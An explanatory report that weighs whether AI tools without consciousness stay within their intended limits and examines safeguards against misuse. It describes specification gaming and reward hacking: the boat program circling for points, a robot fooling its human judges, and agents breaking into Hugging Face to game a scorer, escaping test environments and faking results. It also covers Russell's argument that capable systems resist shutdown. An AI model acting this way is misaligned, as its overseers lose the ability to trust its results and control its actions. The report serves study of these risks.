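# Whether a non-conscious AI tool can be kept within intended limits, and why misuse of capable tools is hard to prevent

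## What a non-conscious tool is, and what counts as misuse

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer programs that do work people normally do by thinking, such as translating a letter, planning a route or writing code. Some people worry about what such a program might do by itself, and others about what people might do with it. According to one argument, an AI system without consciousness has no will of its own, so its makers can keep it to its purpose by designing it well. On the same view, someone who means harm can still use the system to cause it, because the programs that screen requests work on words, while harm depends on meaning, intent and circumstance.

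Both questions concern widely used products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

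### Consciousness, intelligence, goals and generality

Intelligence, feeling, desire and versatility are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. People who call a machine "smart" tend to assume that it also has the other three.

A system has phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, if there is something it is like to be that system. A system without it is non-conscious, whatever else it can do. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from two things that are easy to find in software. Many programs have what philosophers call access consciousness, in the thin sense that the result of one computation guides another. Chatbots also refer to themselves as "I" because their training encourages it, whether or not they have any experience.

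Researchers disagree about whether any AI system has phenomenal consciousness. Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the physical structure of a system, rules it out for neural networks on ordinary chips. Global workspace theory, which ties experience to the broadcasting of selected information across a mind's specialised parts, allows for it. According to VanRullen, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton holds that current language models are already conscious. VanRullen thinks they are not, because he believes experience must be grounded in perception and action. A person knows chocolate by its taste, its smell and the memories attached to it, whereas a language model has only the words that appear around "chocolate" in text. He acknowledges that his assumptions are unproven. The argument therefore assumes that the tool is non-conscious, and it applies only to systems for which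 that is true.

VanRullen borrows a definition of intelligence from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That definition already includes goals and breadth. To keep the properties separate, it is easier to define intelligence as capability, or how well a system does the things it does. Intelligence can then vary independently of experience, at least in principle. Philosophers call an imagined being that behaves just as a conscious person would but feels nothing a "zombie".

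A system pursues a goal when its actions consistently steer towards some outcome. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of a robot that successfully crosses a room without having anything like human beliefs about the room. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and grade it from 0 to 5.

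Five familiar systems come out like this:

| System | Phenomenal consciousness | Intelligence | Pursuit of goals | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly anyone claims it | Next to none | One fixed goal, which a person sets | One task |
| Chess engine | Hardly anyone claims it | Above any human, at chess | One goal, through a long series of moves | One game |
| Protein-structure predictor | Hardly anyone claims it | Far above any human, on protein structure | None in use: it returns a structure and stops | Narrow, with some related uses |
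| Chatbot | In dispute | High in many subjects, with odd gaps | Limited to the request in front of it | Broad |
| Chatbot with internet access and standing instructions | In dispute, on the same grounds | As the chatbot, plus what it can look up | Breaks a task into subgoals and acts on them over time | Broad |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded real systems in this way. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and is the system in their set most like a chess engine, got 2 out of 5 for the complexity of its goals and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, got 3 for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot with access to tools such as a web browser, got 4 for goals and 3 for generality. So the system with tools could pursue more complicated goals without covering a wider range of subjects. The comparison is a little unfair because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the stronger underlying model, and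 the grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements. They did not grade a thermostat or a protein predictor, but the table places both by the same criteria.

The protein predictor is more specialized than a chatbot, so "narrow" is the more useful label for it here. Bengio and colleagues, however, count AlphaFold 3, the best-known system of this type, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs like predicting where small molecules will bind.

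### Tools, agents and intended limits

For this argument, a tool is a system that returns an output when asked and leaves any action to its user. An agent chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that can describe investment strategies and an agent that can place the trades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the tool's position "mediated", meaning that it affects the world only through a person who reads its output and decides what to do.

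There is no sharp line between a tool and an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, instead describes degrees of "agenticness". A system is more agentic if it pursues harder goals, operates in more complex surroundings, copes better with surprises and can work longer without supervision. The paper treats agenticness as distinct from consciousness and self-motivation, and assumes throughout that people set the goals.

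The same model can be a tool or an agent. A chatbot that fetches one web page on request is still close to a tool. It becomes an agent if a developer connects it to a browser and a mailbox and gives it standing instructions, which stay in force without anyone repeating them. *How are AI agents used?* accordingly attributes a system's autonomy to how people configure it, not to which tools it can reach. The thermostat fits neither term well, because it acts without anyone asking but has no real choice of actions. It does count as an agent under one textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

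Others define "agent" much more strictly. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, and that current machines cannot do these things, so AI remains a tool and its human user supplies the goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call a program that books flights unsupervised an agent, while Margaryan would call it a tool. Much of that disagreement is about what the word means. This report uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's weaker sense, because it describes what a system does and leaves open what goes on inside it.

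People build a narrow system for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks that its makers never listed. This difference affects how easily a maker can state a system's intended limits, which are the tasks, outputs and actions the maker means to confine it to. A thermostat's limits fit on a label because it only switches the heating on and off, between 5 and 30 degrees. A chatbot's limits fill long policy documents about which requests to refuse, which advice to give with care and which actions need a person's permission first.

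### Misuse, misalignment, malfunction and accident

Suppose a route planner on a phone directs a driver onto a narrow mountain track, and the car goes over the edge.

If a software fault makes a car's route planner miss a closure recorded on its own map, that is a malfunction, because the system failed to operate as its maker or user intended. If the software and map were both in order but a landslide carried the road away minutes before the car arrived, the result is an accident, because nobody intended it and no fault in the planner caused it.

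A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Suppose the developers of a route planner wanted it to get drivers home quickly and safely, but its training rewarded only saving time. The planner would then favour dangerous tracks because they are short, even though every part of it was working correctly.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system, and it can happen even when the system works correctly. For example, someone who wants a driver hurt could ask a route planner for a remote road, get an accurate answer, and pass it on to the driver as a short cut.

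In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, draw these lines according to which party, if any, has bad intent. They define misuse as a user intending harm against the developer's wishes. Their definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above because the system must cause the harm knowingly, although they interpret "knowingly" very broadly. They would classify harm caused by a planner with no representation of danger as a mistake. They treat structural risks separately. In these cases many parties together cause harm and no single one is at fault, as when every planner in a town sends its traffic down the same lane past a school.

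Real cases are harder to classify. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) cites a study by Lin and colleagues of 158 catastrophic incidents involving navigation systems. They attributed 47 of these to dangerous recommended routes, some along roads that were unpaved, too narrow, or without enough overhead clearance for the vehicle. Whether such a case is malfunction or misalignment depends on whether the makers meant the planner to account for width and clearance, and we can't tell that from the wreck alone.

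Distinguishing malfunction from misuse matters because the remedies differ. Better maps and more testing can fix a malfunctioning route planner, but they don't prevent misuse, and they improve the planner for people who misuse it too. This is an example of dual use, where the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A planner that finds quiet roads is as useful to a robber as to a cyclist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that much more powerful future AI systems would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans even if they were aligned with human goals. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, though they think this is avoidable in principle.

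### How a language model answers, and where safeguards sit

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Developers train it by running billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. After weeks or months, this produces a base model that can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the kind of answer people prefer more likely. When a user types a request, the program splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through the layers to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. "Reasoning" models generate intermediate steps in the same way before the answer.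 This process doesn't check answers against a list of what is permitted, so training only makes some answers more likely than others, and developers have to add any hard limit separately.

A safeguard is any measure, inside or outside the model, meant to stop or reduce misuse. Developers can first remove material from the training data, such as information on dangerous viruses, so that the model never learns it. They can then train the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, by rewarding it for declining them. Both methods change the model's weights.

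The other measures operate outside the model. A content filter is a separate program that classifies requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. It can wrongly block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Account checks apply to the person asking. A company can reserve its riskiest capabilities for users it has vetted, watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, and close accounts. Bengio et al. and Shah et al. both recommend combining several of these measures because one may catch what another misses.

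Who can remove a safeguard also depends on where it is. Filters and account checks run on the company's own computers and work only while the model runs there too. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters (its weights), so users can leave out the filters and checks. Safeguards that the developers train into the weights are included in the download, but users can remove them by retraining the model.

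### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A system without consciousness has no wants.
2. A system without wants stays within its design.
3. The user supplies the purpose.
4. A safeguard has only text and account data to work on.
5. Nobody can read a user's purpose reliably from text and account data.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to the first conclusion, that makers can hold a non-conscious system to its intended limits. They also support premise 3, since a purpose that does not come from the system must come from somewhere else. Premises 3, 4 and 5 lead to the second conclusion, that safeguards cannot reliably distinguish users who mean harm from those who do not. Someone could accept both conclusions, or either one without the other.

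The report tests each premise separately below, but a few of the words need clarifying. A "want" may be a felt desire or only a consistent tendency towards some outcome. The thermostat tends towards 20 degrees and presumably feels nothing. "Design" may mean what the makers built or what they intended, and the planner trained to save minutes matches what they built but not what they intended. "Text" means anything a user submits, including images and files. "Reliably" allows for some failures, but fewer when a single failure can do more harm.

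## Whether a machine without consciousness stays within its limits

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known defence of premises 1 and 2, that a system without consciousness has no wants and that a system without wants stays within its design. He made it in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 2014), a review of books including *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might one day escape human control.

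### The case for premises 1 and 2

Searle had long argued that computers handle symbols without understanding them. In his most famous example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages written in Chinese. He uses a rule book to work out which characters to send back, and the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The man understands none of the messages, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

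In the review, Searle extends this from understanding to motives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), quotes the main steps. Searle argues that a machine that destroys people out of malice must have real malice, which requires consciousness. People design computers to behave as if they had beliefs and desires, but he says computers are not conscious, so they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He applied this even to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his view, Deep Blue had not literally played chess, because it did not know that it was playing.

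Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises his view that computers, like fires and nuclear reactions, have no will and endanger people only when other people misuse them. So Searle would accept the argument's conclusions about both the machine and its user.

The view that a machine without consciousness stays within its limits is plausible because people usually break rules out of hunger, fear, greed or resentment, which they felt before anyone gave them an instruction. A calculator has no such motives. It does nothing unless someone presses a key, and it is hard to say where an urge to do something else would come from.

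Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, thought that conscious machines were possible in principle but that nobody should build them. He argued this in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, a version of which appeared in Wired as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019). He wanted machines that resemble oracles, with no conscience, no fear of death, and no loves or hates to distract them. In *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he adds that engineers can leave out a drive to exist and to beat others because it contributes nothing important to an AI system's competence. He also gave a moral reason for preferring intelligent tools to artificial colleagues in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a public debate with the philosopher David Chalmers transcribed by Brockman (2019). A colleague can take responsibility for a decision, and no AI system was close to being able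 to do that.

Searle thought computers could not have motives. Dennett thought engineers should avoid giving them any, but companies can ignore that advice, and Chalmers expected them to. He pointed out that Tesla's cars at first showed a route and left the driving to a person, and that Tesla then added a button that lets the car follow the route itself. He thought armies and trading firms would feel the same pressure to remove the human operator, because people are slow. Dennett replied that if Chalmers was right about this, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

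The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the newest version of the case in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). He argues that AI systems would be safer if people could prove that they were not conscious and the systems had good grounds to believe it. Such a system would have no selfish reason to object to being switched off or altered, and it could not conclude that its own welfare outweighed that of humans. The argument depends on what the system believes about itself, so the absence of experience would not be enough. Hoel says that AI systems may already be non-conscious, but that without proof none of the benefits follow.

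### Danger without malice

Bostrom did not assume that a dangerous machine would be conscious. MIRI points to two parts of *Superintelligence* that Searle's review does not mention, a passage where Bostrom declines to take a position on whether such a machine would have experiences and a footnote where he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a reply that MIRI quotes, said the worry was about machines that make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means success by whatever measure the designer specified. One problem he saw is that this measure will probably leave out something people care about. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

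Suppose, for example, that a dispatch program divides a driver's 12-hour shift between *d* hours of driving and *r* hours of rest, so that *d* + *r* = 12. The driver delivers ten parcels an hour, and the program's objective is to maximise parcels delivered, which is 10*d*. Each hour of rest means ten fewer parcels, so the best solution is *d* = 12 and *r* = 0. This result involves no ill will toward the driver, only an objective that leaves out rest, which the program's makers cared about. They can add a rule that *r* must be at least 1, and the program will follow it, but it will then set the next thing they forgot, such as driving speed, to whatever value delivers the most parcels. Russell wrote "often" rather than "always" because cutting rest would not increase deliveries if rest and driving did not compete for the same hours.

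Russell's second problem is that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help it complete its task. For example, a dispatch program can't deliver parcels if it is switched off. This answers part of Hoel's case, because a system with no selfish reason to resist shutdown may still have a reason that comes from its task. Hoel grants in a footnote that unselfish reasons to resist could remain. The problem arises only for systems that can model their own shutdown, which the dispatch program cannot do.

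VanRullen quotes a thought experiment of Russell's in which someone analyses a piece of code and finds that running it will destroy the human race. They then learn that running it will also create a conscious machine. Russell says the second fact should not change their prediction. VanRullen also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that capabilities and intentions will matter most in very advanced systems and that consciousness may not matter. Searle would object to the word "intentions", and Bengio's point stands only if the word means what the system's behaviour aims at, whether or not the system feels anything.

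VanRullen turns this into a diagram with intelligence on one axis and consciousness on the other. In it, the risk to humanity's survival rises with intelligence and does not change with consciousness. To explain why, he imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing anything else. He thinks current systems are still low on both axes, so the result would be a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, and it would threaten no one. He admits that the comparison with animals is misleading, and he presents the positions on his diagram as illustrations, not measurements.

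The wand example shows that adding consciousness does not make a system dangerous. Premise 2 depends on a different claim, that removing consciousness makes a system safe, and the example has no bearing on it. Russell's two problems do, since neither involves experience. VanRullen is also discussing human extinction, whereas a system can leave its intended limits even if it is too weak to threaten anybody.

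VanRullen says in a footnote that misuse could also cause catastrophe, but he sets this risk aside because it depends mostly on the characteristics of the system's users. He and Searle disagree about what a machine might do unprompted, but both attribute misuse to the user.

### Systems that met the letter of an objective

Engineers had seen Russell's first problem long before today's chatbots. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it for its score, assuming that a good score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored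 about 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies its stated objective but misses the purpose behind it. Using human judges instead of a score does not prevent it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's judgements of short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. By 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming.

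These old cases are better evidence against premise 2 than anything a modern chatbot does, because hardly anyone thinks a 2016 boat-racing program had experiences. The program left its intended limits even though it felt no resentment or fear and didn't know it was in a race.

MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when its faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The example shows that software can do great damage without malice, but it supports Russell less well than the boat example does, because Knight Capital's code was defective and the boat program worked perfectly.

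Searle's argument does not cover the boat. He considered that a machine might do harm because a conscious person programmed it to, or because it had motives of its own. Nobody programmed the boat to go in circles, and it had no motives in Searle's sense. Training for a higher score produced the behaviour.

Dennett allowed for this. In Brockman's transcript, he describes two ways to build a system with goals. Engineers can work from the top down, choosing the goals and writing them in, which he thought was brittle and harder than people suppose. They can also let systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case, he said, "we will not be in control". In 2019 he was not very worried, because he expected a real autonomous agent to take "many person-centuries" of further work. Since then, developers have used mostly the bottom-up method to build agents that work for days without supervision.

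### Two meanings of "want"

Whether premises 1 and 2 are true depends on what "want" means.

If it means a felt desire, premise 1 is true almost by definition, since a system that feels nothing has no felt desires. But premise 2 then becomes the claim that a system with no felt desires will do what its makers intended, and the boat program is a counterexample. If "design" instead means what the makers built, the boat program did stay within its design. But so does every program, including the ones that go wrong, so on this reading premise 2 gives a maker no reassurance.

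If a want is instead a consistent tendency to steer towards some outcome, premise 1 is false, because a chess engine reliably steers towards checkmate and presumably feels nothing. MIRI illustrates this with a person trapped on a giant chessboard, whom a robotic knight will crush if Deep Blue wins. That person has good reason to care which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, but no reason to care whether it is "really" playing. Premise 2 is more plausible under this definition, because a system that steers towards nothing cannot steer towards the wrong thing, although it can still break down or give a false answer.

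The conclusion does not follow, because no single meaning makes both premises true. The argument looks sound because premise 1 is true on the first meaning and premise 2 is roughly true on the second.

Conscious or not, a system that does less to steer towards outcomes in the world has fewer ways to leave its limits. Dennett's oracles are systems of this kind, as is any tool that gives an answer and stops. A maker can still choose the wrong objective for such a tool, as with the route planner trained only to save time. However, a driver can look at the route and refuse it, whereas nobody reviewed the boat program's actions before they took effect.

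### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, much more capable systems did something similar. While OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to do this. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

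The fullest outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had ways to cheat and were trying to get the scorer to accept the results. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) says that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days on the scorer. People had first assumed that the agents were after the answers, an explanation that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave in July, based on OpenAI's own account.

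If METR is right, the agents did what the boat program did. They pursued a passing score, when OpenAI wanted to know whether they could solve the problems. This explanation doesn't require the agents to hate Hugging Face or want freedom. It involves a "motive" only in the behavioural sense, and METR puts the word in quotation marks when it asks for deeper inquiries into such cases, according to The Decoder.

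Mother Jones describes agents that "sacrificed" themselves for the group, which complicates Russell's second problem. One of them hesitated, then agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail its own test. So these agents did not always protect their own success, even while the group pursued a score very persistently. A system can apparently leave its limits without self-interest, which is a problem for any plan that relies on removing selfish reasons.

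METR's reading warrants caution. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they used AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the hacks. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators, said that the models tended to treat the agents' written reasoning as true. The investigators noticed no lies in the models' analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

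The incident is also weaker evidence than the boat about machines without consciousness, because some people think models like these are conscious, but it is stronger evidence that the problem has persisted as systems have improved. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and faking results.

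### Whether consciousness would restrain a machine

Some researchers think, contrary to Searle, that a machine without consciousness is more dangerous, because nothing inside it restrains it. VanRullen quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that people treat each other well because they recognise that others have experiences, and that only a conscious being can recognise this. Without consciousness, he says, "our computers are sociopaths". He therefore considers making machines conscious a matter of the utmost priority. At least two companies have adopted this as a safety goal.

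VanRullen gives two possible exceptions to his rule that consciousness makes no difference to risk. One is that consciousness might bring empathy. A conscious AI system might then avoid hurting people even where its training had left a gap, though he does not claim that this would happen. Empathy towards humans may also require a body similar to ours, or an ability to work out what others are thinking. Humans are conscious, yet they have caused most of the threats to their own survival so far.

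Another weakness of Graziano's comparison is that human sociopaths are presumably conscious. They feel pleasure, boredom and anger but lack concern for other people. If a conscious being can lack that concern, making a machine conscious would not be enough to make it kind, and might give it the fear of death and the hatreds that Dennett wanted to leave out.

Whether the machine acts also matters. Dennett was happy for his oracles to have no conscience, which seems reasonable for a system that only answers questions, because the person who reads the answer can use their own. Graziano's worry makes more sense for an agent that acts with nobody checking. But even that agent does not have to feel a restraint for it to work, just as a lorry's speed limiter works without any concern for pedestrians. Makers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and put hard limits on what it can do without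 first settling whether it has feelings.

No experiment has tested Graziano's claim directly. That would take two systems with the same abilities and training, one conscious and the other not, and a way to tell which was which.

VanRullen's second exception is that some abilities, perhaps including general reasoning and forming new concepts, may depend on consciousness. He calls this "conscious supremacy", a term he adapts from the scientist Ken Mogi. If it is true, non-conscious systems will stop improving at some point, and companies that want more capable ones will have to make them conscious, intentionally or not. The most dangerous systems would then be conscious, although the danger would still come from their abilities. This would also give premise 2 some support, since non-conscious systems could never become capable enough for the worst outcomes. But they could still leave their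 limits in smaller ways, as the boat did, and they might become very capable before they stop improving. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face are not conscious, such break-ins are already within the abilities of non-conscious systems.

VanRullen notes that no dangerous system would ever exist if both exceptions held, so that only conscious systems could become highly capable and consciousness always brought empathy. He calls this "probably wishful thinking".

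### If consciousness cannot be ruled out

The argument assumes that the system is not conscious, but nobody can currently show this for a given chatbot. Hoel reports that the latest attempt to combine many theories into one estimate gave results from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in an earlier draft of Eric Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that "we will not know in time".

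Consciousness matters less than it seems to for keeping a system within its limits. If objectives and abilities determine what a system does, its makers must do the same work whether or not it is conscious. MIRI compares the situation to living near bears. People can predict what a bear will do, and protect themselves from it, without deciding whether it is conscious, though the answer affects how they ought to treat it.

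Whether an AI system is conscious could also affect how its makers may treat it. Chalmers, in Brockman's transcript, says that a system deserves moral consideration if and only if it is conscious, and that people could not simply use conscious systems as tools. Other philosophers think moral consideration depends on the capacity to feel good or bad. On either view, if a system qualifies, it becomes harder to justify some ordinary ways of controlling it, such as switching it off, resetting its memory, running many copies of it and putting it through hostile tests. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, ask what it would mean morally to turn such a system off for a while, or to copy it and run the copies separately.

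There are two main proposals for acting under this uncertainty. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends treating AI systems as non-conscious until compelling evidence shows otherwise, partly because treating them as conscious could paralyse important systems and let people avoid liability. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that failing to recognise a conscious system could have worse consequences than the opposite mistake. The first proposal is a reasonable rule for who has to produce evidence, but it can't establish premise 1 because it isn't evidence that a system feels nothing. VanRullen adds a safety reason for caution, since a conscious system might become dangerous if people mistreated it.

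Hoel wants to avoid the dilemma by building systems that no credible theory would count as conscious. The clearest example is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in one step and has almost no inner workings for a theory to apply to. A table that could hold a conversation would be astronomically large, so Hoel proposes making practical designs more like one. Hoel expects that a system proven not to be conscious might still game its objective or deceive people, and that humans could still use it in "incredibly dangerous ways".

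## Limits that can be built into a tool, and how far they hold

The makers of an AI system can restrict what it outputs, restrict what it can do, keep dangerous knowledge out of it, or train it to refuse. These methods work the same way whether or not the system is conscious, but all of them get weaker as the system becomes more general. Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy assistant starts as a table of medicines that should not be taken together and ends as a language model that talks to customers.

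### A closed set of outputs

A chess engine can only return moves, so it can't give medical advice. However much it calculates, the last step of the program picks one of the legal moves, of which White has 20 at the start of a game.

The first pharmacy assistant is just as limited. A pharmacist enters two medicines, and the program looks up the pair in a table and shows one of three notes: "no known interaction", "check the dose" or "do not combine". If the pharmacy stocks 2,000 medicines, the table has 2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. A team of pharmacists could check them all, given enough time, and no customer could get the program to show a fourth note.

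This guarantee covers only which outputs are possible. A note can still be wrong, and a correct output can still do damage, depending on what people connect it to. In MIRI's giant chessboard example, an engine that returns only legal moves crushes someone because its moves control a robotic knight.

Customers will soon want to ask questions in their own words and get an explanation back. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word answers. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to check. (Hoel's conversational lookup table is impossibly large for the same reason.) The makers can no longer approve every output in advance, so they lose the guarantee.

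They could keep it by letting a language model read the customer's question but reply only with one of the three notes. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a similar point about tasks in general. A translation program, for example, can use wide knowledge of the world to translate better and still only translate. But the pharmacy would then lose the explanations, which were the reason for using a language model.

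### Least authority

An assistant that can write anything may still be fairly safe if very little happens as a result of what it writes. Under the principle of least authority, a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains where to enforce this. A language model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program called an interpreter reads the request and contacts the external software that does the job. (Programmers call this external software "tools", a different sense of the word from the one in the argument.) The interpreter follows fixed rules, so developers can put the permission check there. If the model has no permission to delete records, a request to delete one fails, however persuasive its wording.

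The second pharmacy assistant is a language model that can read the interaction table and the record of the patient at the counter. It can't change the record, open anyone else's or send messages. If it malfunctions or a customer tricks it, the worst outcome is bad advice or a leak from one person's record. For a general system, restricting access in this way is the strongest of the four limits, because nobody has to predict what the model will write. But it depends on the surrounding code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

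A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. Adam and colleagues give the example of a program that writes a file, as its description says, but also logs the size of the text, which the description omits. Developers have published thousands of servers that offer programs to language models. Inspecting the servers' code is slow, and impossible when the owner keeps it secret.

Permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to start a project by copying a settings file from an older one, and then asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes the key. They saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, without anyone attacking the system.

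The pharmacy has the same problem once its assistant can both read records and message doctors, because it can send a record to the wrong doctor. Three permissions make three pairs to check, but 20 permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. More useful assistants need more permissions, and the number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of permissions.

A blanket rule, such as blocking all network access, would have protected the key. But Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such a rule quickly because it gets in the way of ordinary work. Asking users to approve every action has a similar weakness, since people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

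They propose analysing each external program's code in advance to list everything it could do. The program's developers also put a small barrier, or sandbox, around each risky operation to check its details when it runs. A sandbox might allow writing to the project folder but not to the computer's system settings. In early experiments on one real server, the method correctly verified the sandboxes and found operations that lacked one.

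They assume that the user is trustworthy and that someone has already written the right policy. Those assumptions are reasonable when the aim is to protect users from careless software, but they leave out misuse by the users themselves. Permissions restrain a malicious user only if someone else sets them. A pharmacy chain can set them for its counter staff, but people who run an agent on their own laptop usually choose its permissions themselves.

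### Missing knowledge

Permissions do not stop a customer from acting on the assistant's answer at home. To prevent that, developers can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text from a model's training data, to produce models that knew little about biological threats but as much as usual about everything else. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless questions on related subjects such as the genetics of viruses.

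The filter has two stages. It first searches each document for terms that a language model drew from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest can go to a classifier, a small program trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

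They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. For another model, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents in that phase.

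A model can easily beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, while guessing scores 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

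The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Casper told the University of Oxford that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the paper, he and his co-authors are more cautious. They write that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 can run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

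Filtering removed the knowledge from the models' weights, but the models could still use it when it was supplied to them. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when they could see the abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made them much worse at answering from the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both supplied information and further training.

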